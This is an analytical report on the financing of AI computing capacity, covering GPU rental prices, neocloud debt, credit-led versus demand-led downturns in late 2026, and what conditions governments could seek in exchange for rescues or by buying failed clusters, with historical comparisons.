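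Chip makers have started to guarantee some of this debt. In one programme, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's unsold capacity at prices agreed in advance, typically for six years. In an example by Nishball and colleagues, the promised price is $3.68 per GPU-hour in the first year and averages $2.36 over the six. If the neocloud finds a customer who pays $6.75, it keeps the first $3.68 and gives Nvidia 40% of the rest, or $1.23. If it has to rent to Nvidia instead, it makes roughly no profit but can still repay its loan. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of about $35 billion of debt on Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

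Nvidia's largest known guarantee, for $105 billion, covers OpenAI's lease obligations to SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) adds that OpenAI agreed in return to use only Nvidia equipment at the site, a campus in Ohio. Nvidia used a promise of future money to limit OpenAI's choice of equipment, and a government might use chips to obtain similar conditions. The guarantee starts only when financing, land, power and equipment purchases are under way, so it doesn't help a project that can't find a lender.

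All of this depends on developers' promises to buy computing power for years to come. Anthropic's filing of early November listed $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that this excluded $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. A week later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that was due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September. That $70.7 billion is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company needs more growth or more money from investors to pay it.

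Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of these commitments, almost a quarter, depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. The original SpaceX lease totaled nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), but it had a 90-day notice clause, so after the initial period Anthropic was firmly bound to only about $3.75 billion of that.

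### A loan on 5,000 chips

The advance rate is the share of a cluster's cost that a lender will finance. In November 2026 a figure circulated that lenders had cut it from 80% to 50%. Suppose a neocloud wants to install 5,000 chips at $50,000 each, Cheah's figure for an H100, so that the cluster costs $250 million. The loan runs for five years at 9%, with equal annual payments:

| | 80% advance rate | 50% advance rate |
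| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan | $200m | $125m |
| Cash the operator must find | $50m | $125m |
| Annual loan payment | $51m | $32m |
| Chips that an operator with $50m can install | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The operator needs two and a half times as much cash for the same cluster. With only $50 million, it builds a cluster 60% smaller, or none if its tenant needs all 5,000 chips.

The effect on the rent the operator needs to charge is much smaller. If shareholders want 20% a year and lenders want 9%, the average cost of financing rises from 11.2% to 14.5%. To recover $250 million over five years with every chip rented all the time, the operator would need about $1.68 per GPU-hour after running costs, up from $1.55. Raising the interest rate on the original loan from 9% to 15% adds about 19 cents per GPU-hour to the loan payments. Customers who were paying $5 or more an hour for a newer chip in 2026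 would hardly have noticed either increase. A credit squeeze affects rents mostly by stopping clusters from being built, and much less by raising operators' costs.

Tenants can fill part of the gap by paying in advance. At April's price for a one-year H100 contract, the annual rent on 5,000 chips would be $105 million. An operator with an 80% loan could cover the remaining $50 million by collecting about half of that rent up front. If the loan covered only 50%, a full year's rent in advance would still leave the operator $20 million short.

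The 80% in the November figure can be traced to Nishball and colleagues, who gave 70% to 80% as the usual range in July. The origin of the 50% is unclear, and it doesn't match the loans whose terms are public. CoreWeave's August loan finances 70% of the cost of its chips. The lease that SpaceX filed on 4 December covers up to $51.3 billion of equipment, of which the leasing company finances 85%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. These deals don't rule out 50% for a small neocloud with a weak tenant, since CoreWeave signed before the worst of the autumn's tightening and SpaceX has an investment-grade rating. But it is safer to use 50% to test the effects of a squeeze than to describe the whole market.

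A cut of that size could also have more than one cause. Lenders usually want a cluster's cash flow, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments. In the example, a $200 million loan therefore requires about $1.53 per GPU-hour. A lender would offer only $125 million if it expected 95 cents, or if it still expected $1.53 but now wanted cash flow of about 2.1 times the payments. In the first case the lender is worried about demand for chips, while in the second it is short of money or less willing to take risks. The advance rate is 50% in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which kind of downturn has begun.

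### When the lenders pull back

Lenders can become cautious for reasons largely unrelated to demand for AI. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September, which drew attention to the many companies borrowing to buy chips, as The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said technology companies' huge bond sales were crowding out other borrowers. In Asia, banks held back loans because the American rule on remote access might hurt their clients, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026).

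Renters would notice very little at first, because chips already in data centres would keep running and tenants would keep paying the rents in their contracts. The damage would be to clusters due to open two or three quarters later. Operators would cancel orders because they couldn't raise the money, or because the cost of the loan would use up the profit. A project expected to return 12% is not worth building if borrowing costs nearly that much.

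Developers whose customers still want more then compete for a stock of chips that is growing more slowly. Rents hold or rise, queues lengthen and chip owners can demand bigger prepayments. The same fall in markets makes it harder for developers that depend on investors' money to raise it, so a startup that urgently needs chips may lose them to a company with more cash. Rents can therefore stay high while many developers are renting less than they want.

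Two things would limit the rise in rents. First, factories would keep making chips, and hyperscalers may buy those that neoclouds can't finance. Total supply would then fall by less than the neoclouds' cancelled orders, although small renters would probably find fewer short contracts. Second, developers that run out of money would eventually stop bidding, however useful the chips would be to them.

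Some neoclouds would default, but their chips would still exist. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal from 2025 that lets lenders take over xAI's Colossus cluster and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money. The lenders would need people who know how to run the cluster. McNulty cites a failure rate of about 9% a year for data-centre GPUs, which would mean about 450 failures a year in a cluster of 5,000. A badly managed handover could take capacity off the market while it was scarce.

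### When the customers pull back

A demand-led downturn starts with AI's paying customers, who might find that coding agents save less than they hoped, or might switch to cheaper models that need fewer chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while Anthropic remains bound to its suppliers.

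A developer in that position would probably first cancel the commitments it could end cheaply, starting with leases on 90 days' notice. It might also use suppliers' delays to get out of contracts. London-based Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic, and if Nscale delivers late, Anthropic may be able to end it without liability, according to Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*. Tenants have more reason to cancel a late cluster when rents are falling than when chips are scarce. After that, the developer would sublet spare servers, ask its landlords for lower rents and, if it ran out of cash, default.

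The operator then has to find a new tenant at the market rent. In the example, payments on the 80% loan come to $1.17 per GPU-hour. If rent after running costs falls to 80 cents, the operator cannot cover those payments, but it still loses less by renting the chips out than by switching them off. A lender that takes over the cluster faces the same choice. Debt therefore does not stop rents from falling, and widespread defaults might push them lower by transferring clusters to owners who want to recover some cash quickly.

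Operators can face this problem even if no tenant breaks a contract. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that CoreWeave's August loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. If the neocloud in the example had a three-year tenant, it would still owe about $90 million when the tenant left. In a shortage it could easily rent the chips out again, perhaps for more money, but in a glut its three-year-old chips would compete with newer ones at falling prices.

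Guarantees would move some of the losses to stronger companies. Nvidia might have to rent capacity it doesn't need at above-market prices, while trying to sell new chips to the same industry. The hyperscalers would suffer too. *Portents Of Doom* quotes an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic owe about half of the $2.1 trillion that customers have promised to four big cloud companies.

Each kind of downturn can lead to the other. Falling rents make chips worse collateral, so lenders lend a smaller share of their value and companies build fewer clusters. A year or two later, the reduced supply may help rents recover. A credit squeeze that lasts long enough will bankrupt developers that depend on new investment, and their chips will return to the market.

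### Telling them apart

The clearest signs come from tenants and rents, because lenders' behaviour looks much the same in both cases:

| What to look at | Credit-led downturn | Demand-led downturn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rents | Hold or rise after borrowing becomes harder | Fall, often before lenders react |
| Available chips | Few, with long waits | Unsold servers and many sublets |
| Prepayments | Landlords ask for more | Landlords accept less |
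| Expiring leases | Tenants renew, even on old chips | Tenants leave or demand discounts |
| Developers' sales | Keep growing | Slow down or fall |
| New clusters | Tenants are ready but loans are not | Operators can't find tenants |

A fall in rents does not by itself show that demand has fallen, because rents also drop when many new chips arrive at once. If new supply were the cause, developers' sales and the total number of chips in use should both keep growing.

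### The evidence from late 2026

Credit was getting easier in the first half of the year. In June, Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of bonds at 7% to build a data centre for CoreWeave, compared with 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). But in September, a bond for a CoreWeave data centre paid 9.25%, 2.7 percentage points more than similar bonds, according to a Wallstreetcn headline.

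That autumn, the developer CleanSpark had to offer investors concessions even to finance a data centre for Meta, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. It sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with interest of 7.875%. All four high-yield data-centre deals since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. Investors still believed that Meta would pay its rent, but they wanted more compensation for the risk that the building would be late. A $5 billion deal for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway also needed high interest rates and a special provision on credit ratings, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in October in *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*.

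CoreWeave's own bonds fell hardest. The company issued them in June at 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost about $1.2 million a year, according to Reuters figures cited in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). CoreWeave still pays the original rate on the bonds it has already sold, but new unsecured borrowing would probably have cost it close to 15%.

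Musk wrote on 25 October that debt markets had almost entirely shut out companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, largely agrees, and expects companies with power and strong credit to buy the others cheaply. Musk's SpaceX competes with the neoclouds and would benefit from their collapse. Musk's claim is also too strong, because Lambda had borrowed $1 billion at 6.78% that same month. But Lambda had two highly rated customers, and Musk's description may well have been accurate for a neocloud serving only startups.

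By December, credit had become very selective but was still available. In November, banks tightened terms even on some projects with hyperscaler guarantees, and neoclouds shelved bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of Reuters' reporting. A $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore, in Indonesia, had already missed its October target for bringing in other lenders. Yet SpaceX could still finance 85% of its very large lease in December.

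From July to October, lenders became more cautious while rents for new chips were still high or rising. That fits the start of a credit-led downturn, except that it was too early for unbuilt clusters to have raised rents. The signs from November are mixed. The unsold servers and sublets that The Information reported fit a demand-led downturn, but Anthropic's growing bill from SpaceX and the reported shortage of large clusters do not. Most likely, new supply and some overordering by startups had caught up with demand for small clusters, while the largest developers still wanted more computing power than they could get.

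Contract prices suggest that customers expected the shortage to ease. Between May and November, the spot rent on a B200 rose by 28%, the price of a 12-month contract by 22% and that of a 24-month contract by 14%, according to Silicon Data's figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If customers had expected a credit squeeze to leave the market short of chips in 2027 and 2028, they should have bid up the longer contracts at least as much as the spot rent. The evidence isn't conclusive, because landlords who need a long contract to get a loan may sell it at a discount.

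### Did scarce credit or strong demand keep rents high?

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis make the best case that tight credit is keeping rents high. They wrote in July that chip production had been the main constraint early in the year, but financing was becoming one of the biggest obstacles. In their model, a neocloud that rented out GB300s on one-year contracts, without a guarantee from Nvidia, would earn a return of about 41% a year. Returns like that normally attract builders until rents come down, but lenders would finance little except five-year deals backed by a highly rated company. Only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some wanted the entire rent in advance. SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to lenders, so it has an interest in telling them that they are missing an opportunity, but its account explains why startups with plenty of cash could not get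 short contracts.

The gap between short and long contracts adds less evidence than it seems to. The model starts with a one-year rent of $6.75, compared with about $4.00 for a six-year contract. Most of that gap exists because rents are expected to fall as newer chips arrive. Averaged over six years, successive one-year rentals should earn only slightly more than $4.00, with the extra as payment for the risk of having to find new tenants. Scarce credit may have widened the gap, but by far less than the full $2.75.

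The timing of the rent increases supports the case for strong demand. H100 rents jumped in February and March, and B200 rents reached their first peak at the end of May, while borrowing was becoming cheaper. If scarce credit had been the main cause, easier borrowing should have reduced the pressure on rents. Developers also had paying customers for the extra computing power, and renewed their leases even on old chips. In the autumn, CleanSpark and others still accepted worse terms rather than wait. Connor Minnaar, who manages bond investments at Manulife, told The Information that for many of these companies the cost of financing mattered less than getting capacity running quickly.

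Clusters opening in spring 2026 needed loans in 2025, when borrowing cost more, so the timing fits the credit explanation. But lenders who refused to finance chips on short contracts that year were mostly making the same bad forecast about rents as everyone else. More credit would have helped only if somebody had wanted to borrow for a business that looked likely to lose money.

More loans would not have produced many more working clusters in 2026. Memory and advanced chips were scarce in the spring. By October, construction had not begun on half of the large data centres announced for the year, according to market research cited by Bryant. He blames shortages of equipment, labour and power, as well as choosier lenders. Morgan Stanley expected American developers to lack about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips sold through 2028. These bottlenecks keep rents up by limiting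 supply, whether or not lenders are willing to lend.

Strong demand and physical shortages therefore explain most of the rise in rents in 2026. Scarce credit probably made short contracts harder to find from about the middle of the year. Its larger effect may come in 2027, when the clusters that lenders refused to fund in the autumn would have opened. An early test comes in January, when Anthropic can first give notice under one of its SpaceX agreements. If it keeps the chips while neoclouds are still struggling to borrow, the cause is more likely to be scarce credit than weak demand.

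## What governments could demand in a downturn

A developer running out of money can't be choosy about conditions, but it will accept them only in return for something it needs. In a credit-led downturn, its customers are still buying, so it would benefit from both chips and cash. In a demand-led downturn, it is probably already paying for more chips than it can use, and needs cash.

### Four offers to a developer short of money

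Suppose a developer would have to pay 15% to borrow, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in October 2026. A government could lend it chips, lend it money, sign a long contract to buy its services, or guarantee its debts. The table shows the value of one example of each, assuming that H100s rent for $2.40 an hour in the credit-led case, the price of a one-year contract in April, and $1.20 in the demand-led case.

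| Offer | Credit-led downturn | Demand-led downturn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 H100-class chips, free for a year | $105m of rent saved, plus a premium for getting chips at once | $53m at most, and nothing for a developer with idle chips |
| $105m lent at 7% | $8m a year of interest saved, or far more if nobody else will lend | The same saving, but other lenders are more likely to refuse |
| Five-year purchase contract that earns the developer $100m a year after running costs | Enough security to borrow about $300m now | The same loan, and income to replace lost sales |
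| Guarantee of $1bn of debt | $80m a year of interest saved | At least as much, and possibly the company's survival |

Only the chips are worth less in the demand-led downturn, when rents are lower and nobody has to wait. A company that must pay for 10,000 chips but now needs only 6,000 has no use for 5,000 more, and it can't use GPU-hours to pay its landlord. The government could let the company sublet the public chips, but the company would then be selling into a falling market, and a cash grant would be simpler.

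Money, by contrast, buys more computing power in a glut. The $105 million rents 44 million GPU-hours at $2.40 and 88 million at $1.20, and it can also pay wages or buy the developer out of a lease. Cash can carry a premium too, because lenders ration money much as cloud companies ration chips. A company that will close next month without a loan might accept conditions that cost nearly as much as the company would be worth if it survived. In a credit squeeze both chips and cash carry a premium, but when customers leave, the premium on chips disappears and the premium on cash probably grows.

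The purchase contract works through private lenders. If lenders require cash flow of 1.3 times the loan payments, $100 million a year supports annual payments of $77 million, enough to repay a five-year loan of about $300 million at 9%. The government gets computing for its money but takes on the price risk. If it agrees to pay $2.40 an hour and rents then halve, it pays twice the market rate until the contract ends. American agencies can usually cancel contracts for convenience, and Congress normally approves funding one year at a time, so a cautious lender would count only the payments the government could not avoid.

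A guarantee is tempting because it costs the government nothing on the day it is signed, but the cost to the public will generally be highest when the developer most wants the guarantee. To illustrate with invented percentages, a developer in a credit squeeze might have a 5% chance of default, and the government might recover half of the debt, for an expected loss of $25 million on the $1 billion. If customers are leaving, the chance of default might be 40% and the recovery 30%, for an expected loss of $280 million.

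Desperate companies also make unreliable promises. A developer close to bankruptcy might readily agree to let government evaluators test its next three models, but the government gains nothing if the developer never builds them. In a demand-led downturn, a government would do better to ask for things the developer can hand over at once, such as shares, the weights of an existing model or access for evaluators that week.

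### Buying a failed cluster

A government could also wait for companies to fail, then buy their machines. In *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, Kulp (2026) quotes an expert who expects a failed neocloud's assets to be repriced and perhaps sold.

The most developed proposal is in *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University. Congress would authorise state AI clusters and the organisations that run the national laboratories to buy data centres at fire-sale prices. The data centres would become a public cloud, possibly as part of the National AI Research Resource. Ramzanali warns against government bidders pushing prices up, and mentions that companies could instead lease surplus capacity to public systems. In *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, MacCarthy (2025) would start with the power supply, and wants agencies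 to plan now to acquire distressed energy infrastructure.

IntuitionLabs, a vendor that collects price estimates, put a new server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026. At the midpoint, a cluster of 5,000 chips would cost $178 million. In a downturn, a government might buy it for half that, or $89 million. Some evidence for this discount comes from data centres whose owners have sold bonds backed by them. CRA's *Data center valuations and potential disputes* (2026) reports that these data centres were appraised at $2.24 billion on average, while the rating agency S&P thought they would fetch $1.13 billion in a distressed sale. Half price is only a starting point, because those estimates use a method for commercial property, and chips age much faster than buildings.

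The state then has to run it:

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 10 cents per chip per hour | $4.4m |
| Data-centre space | 7 megawatts at $180 per kilowatt a month | $15.1m |
| Staff | 30 people at $250,000 each | $7.5m |
| Replacement of failed chips | 9% a year, bought at half price | $8.0m |
| Total | | $35.0m |

If the chips have three useful years left, the total cost is $194 million. With the chips busy 80% of the time, the cluster supplies 105 million GPU-hours at about $1.85 each. Compared with renting, the state saves $58 million if the market rent is $2.40 per GPU-hour and loses $68 million if it is $1.20.

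A half-price cluster is therefore a bargain in a credit squeeze but a poor purchase in a glut, when most of the offers would come. Running costs alone are $1.00 per GPU-hour, so at a rent of $1.20 the state should pay no more than about $21 million for the cluster, 88% below the price of new servers.

The result also depends on how long the chips last. If they have two years left instead of three, the saving in the credit squeeze shrinks from $58 million to $9 million. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* notes that a chip is worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than its output earns, even if it still works. Companies disagree about when that happens. According to Hashrate Index, Amazon shortened the assumed life of its servers in 2025, and Meta lengthened its own in the same quarter. Used A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still sold for about $7,800 to $18,900.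 These prices suggest that three more years is not too optimistic for an H100, at least while other chips are scarce.

Staff matter out of proportion to their cost. McNulty points out that a lender can't see whether the people who know a cluster's quirks are still there. A state would therefore need to hire the operating team before the sale, or at least before its members found other jobs. South Korea's shortage of engineers shows how hard such people can be to replace.

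The site may be the best part of the purchase, since a powered site would still be useful in the next shortage. Feeley expects most of what creditors recover from failed neoclouds to come from powered sites and grid connections, with the chips treated like ageing inventory. A state that already had a suitable site would save $15 million a year, but at $1.20 an hour it would still lose $23 million on the chips.

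Buying chips in a glut gives the government little power over companies until chips are scarce again. At $1.20 per chip-hour, using 5,000 of the cluster's chips for 90 days is worth $13 million to a developer that can pay rent. A startup that has lost its investors can't pay even that rate, so it might accept many conditions in return for free chips, but it would accept at least as many for $13 million in cash. University researchers would be glad of the machines, so the purchase can be good research policy, but the conditions they would accept would hardly burden them.

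### Cheap fibre after the telecoms bust

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers could use. MacCarthy counts 23 telecoms companies that went bankrupt when the boom ended. Private buyers took over much of the network at a small fraction of its cost. VSNL, an Indian company, agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for Tyco's undersea cables, which had cost more than $2 billion. Singapore's ST Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had built one of the world's largest networks.

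Some of the buyers were public-spirited. A group of American universities formed National LambdaRail in 2003 and used surplus fibre to build a research network, which is close to what Ramzanali proposes for chips. But fibre lasts for decades, so its new owners could wait for demand from online video. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer's Open Markets Institute report against any rescue of the AI industry, puts the physical life of an AI chip at less than ten years, and much less if it runs at full capacity.

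The Global Crossing sale also shows how a government can get concessions without buying anything. As a foreign company, ST Telemedia could not complete the purchase without American approval. Before giving it, the security agencies obtained an agreement that the network would have an operations centre in the United States, which officials could visit at 30 minutes' notice, and that screened American citizens would handle surveillance requests.

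### Banks and carmakers

The American bank rescue of 2008 is the usual example of weak conditions. In October the Treasury allotted the first $125 billion to nine large banks in exchange for preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and normally carry no vote. The dividend was 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years. The Treasury also got warrants, or rights to buy ordinary shares at a set price, worth 15% of its investment. The banks needed permission to raise their dividends and had to limit some executive pay, but they did not have to lend the money or report how they used it.

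Warren Buffett's company had just struck a much harder bargain. In September it put $5 billion into Goldman Sachs at 10% a year, with warrants worth 100% of the investment. A panel appointed by Congress later estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion in 2008 for assets worth about $176 billion.

The generosity was partly deliberate. The Treasury wanted healthy banks to take the money along with weak ones, so that accepting it would not mark a bank as weak. Any programme that offers every bank the same terms has to make them acceptable to the bank that needs help least.

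The Open Markets Institute adds that the law banned new "golden parachutes" (large payments to departing executives) but let executives collect those in their existing contracts. The insurer AIG paid more than $165 million in retention bonuses months after its rescue.

General Motors and Chrysler had to give up much more. In December 2008 the government lent them $17.4 billion, enough for a few months, and asked for plans to cut their debts and labour costs. President Obama rejected both plans in March 2009. GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, left at the government's request and, according to the Open Markets Institute, received a $20 million payment. Chrysler got 30 days to agree a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat, and GM got 60 days to write a tougher plan.

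Each company then went through bankruptcy in about six weeks, with public loans to keep its factories running. GM's bondholders exchanged $27 billion of debt for a tenth of the new company, plus warrants, and the Treasury took about 61%. GM dropped brands such as Pontiac. At Chrysler, Fiat began with 20% and could earn another 15% by meeting three goals, one of which was to build a 40-mile-per-gallon car in the United States.

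That last term could be adapted for AI. A government might take a 10% stake in a developer and return part of it each time a new model passed an outside safety test. The developer would then have a reason to cooperate long after it had spent the money.

Open Markets Institute puts the total for the carmakers' rescue at $80 billion, including aid to the companies' lending arms, and the Treasury recovered about $9 billion less than that. But the Treasury got real changes in how the companies operated, mainly because no private lender would replace it and because it paid in stages, so it could refuse the larger sum if the companies' plans were not good enough. Its threat to let a carmaker fail was also more believable than a threat to let a dozen large banks fail together.

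### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy almost 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Congress had already provided the money for grants to the semiconductor industry and a secure chip programme, and Intel was counting on receiving it. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, which gave it a paper gain of almost $1.9 billion on the first day.

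The government got very little say in Intel, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The new agreement also removed the construction milestones Intel had needed to reach before receiving grants. Some restrictions remained, including a ban on using the money for dividends or share buybacks. In effect, the government exchanged part of its influence over Intel's behaviour for shares.

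The government's bargaining power over Intel came from money Intel expected but had not yet received. A government that had promised a developer grants, tax credits or a large contract could use the same tactic in a downturn. If it wants safety tests, it has to write them into the agreement, because a 10% stake with no board seat does not provide them.

### The argument over a backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, in practice a guarantee that would let companies borrow more cheaply. She withdrew the remark after a public outcry. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, adding, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." MacCarthy urges policymakers to take that statement at face value.

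David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, promptly ruled out a federal bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed. If officials believe this, it strengthens their bargaining position, because they can walk away from talks with any single company. The argument would be less convincing if all of the developers were in trouble at once.

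Altman left open another kind of help, suggesting that governments could build and own computing capacity, or commit to buying large amounts and decide how to use it. He said this should benefit governments, not companies. But any company selling computing power in a downturn would welcome such a large customer, and a purchase contract attracts less anger than a guarantee.

Later that month Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. Open Markets Institute treats this as a hint that the industry might need help, but the evidence is thin because the post did not mention public money. Ramzanali reports more concrete evidence. Analysts at J.P. Morgan added up what private capital markets could contribute to AI construction and found a gap of $1.4 trillion, which they labelled a need for "alternative capital/government".

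By June 2026, with the market booming, President Trump was talking about ownership instead. He told reporters that a partnership with the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The idea surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. The companies had little reason to agree, since private investors were eager to buy their shares.

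Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would go further in a crash. They propose turning the two companies' research into something like national laboratories and running their computing as a public utility. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said in September that the leading AI developers should ask the government to "nationalise us, please" because of their liabilities. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, thinks the same reasoning applies to the debt that finances the data centres, and that the government will end up bearing the risk.

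Opposition to a bailout grew louder in November, as lenders tightened their terms. The Revolving Door Project (2026), in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, asked Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, had argued in August that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. From the right, Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, warned that Washington was drifting towards the "too big to fail" doctrine of 2008.

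Some critics say the rescue has already begun, with a bill in Congress to speed up construction permits. Raskin (2026), in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA*, objects that it would remove environmental laws that give the public a say on data centres. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call it part of a wider plan to shield AI from economic reality. Calling the permitting changes a bailout seems a stretch, because faster permits help companies that have the money and customers to build, and do little for one that can't pay its debts. They are still a benefit, and the government could have asked for something in return.

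The campaign on the left is smaller than the number of articles suggests. Gyauch-Lewis works for the Revolving Door Project, and Scherer wrote the Open Markets Institute's report. But opposition from both parties would make a rescue politically difficult, so officials could truthfully tell a developer that they could not get a generous offer through Congress. A complete ban would go too far, because the government could then no longer offer help in exchange for conditions. Ramzanali, who also opposes bailouts, says that any relief should at least bring the public a benefit such as shares.

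### Acting in time and making the terms last

Public budgets also tighten in a downturn. In 2008 Congress still approved $700 billion within about two weeks of the Treasury's request, because it feared for the whole financial system. There was no comparable fund after the telecoms bust, which did not threaten the banks in the same way. An AI crash that stayed within the technology industry would probably resemble the telecoms case. A national government could still afford a cluster like the one above, but most American states have to balance their budgets, and the $35 million a year to run it would be easy to cut.

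Governments also often have to arrange rescues quickly. In 2023 regulators decided over a single weekend to guarantee all the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, including those too large for the usual insurance. The carmakers' case suggests that governments can gain time by lending enough for three months and negotiating the rest afterwards. An AI developer might have to admit government evaluators on the first day of the short loan and accept a full set of safety conditions before getting the larger one. Officials could also write the terms in advance. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* asks Congress to attach enforceable conditions to every federal investment in AI, which would at least spare officials from drafting them during a crisis.

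Creditors and big cloud companies may acquire a failing neocloud's chips before a government can. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports that by October investors were already asking how many neoclouds the market could support. Lenders often have first claim on a failed company's chips, and Open Markets Institute expects the big cloud companies to buy struggling neoclouds before anyone else can. Chrysler's secured lenders also had first claim, but they accepted $2 billion for $6.9 billion of debt because nobody except the government would pay to keep the company running. A government could not get similar terms from a neocloud's lenders if Microsoft or Google were also bidding.

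A government that loses the auction can still set conditions if the winner needs its approval, as the buyer of Global Crossing did. Competition authorities could, for example, let a hyperscaler buy a neocloud only if it reserved a tenth of the chips for researchers at a fixed price. They would have to be willing to block the sale, and in 2008 regulators were unwilling to block sales. They helped JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to absorb up to $30 billion of the losses.

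Conditions are hardest to keep in place once the market recovers. Ten large banks repaid $68 billion in June 2009, eight months after the first bailout payments, partly to escape limits on pay that Congress had tightened that February. A developer would likewise repay early to escape a safety condition it disliked. However, the Treasury kept its warrants after the banks repaid, and earned billions of dollars from them. A government could set a minimum term for outside testing, so that early repayment would not end it. It could also ask for something irreversible, such as the release of model weights, which a company can't take back once thousands of people have downloaded them.

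Duties meant to last for decades probably need a law. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* describes how the American government subsidised the railroads in the nineteenth century without setting rules for their conduct. The railroads used their market power to favour some customers and towns over others, and Congress had to create a regulator in 1887 to stop them, long after it had granted the subsidies.
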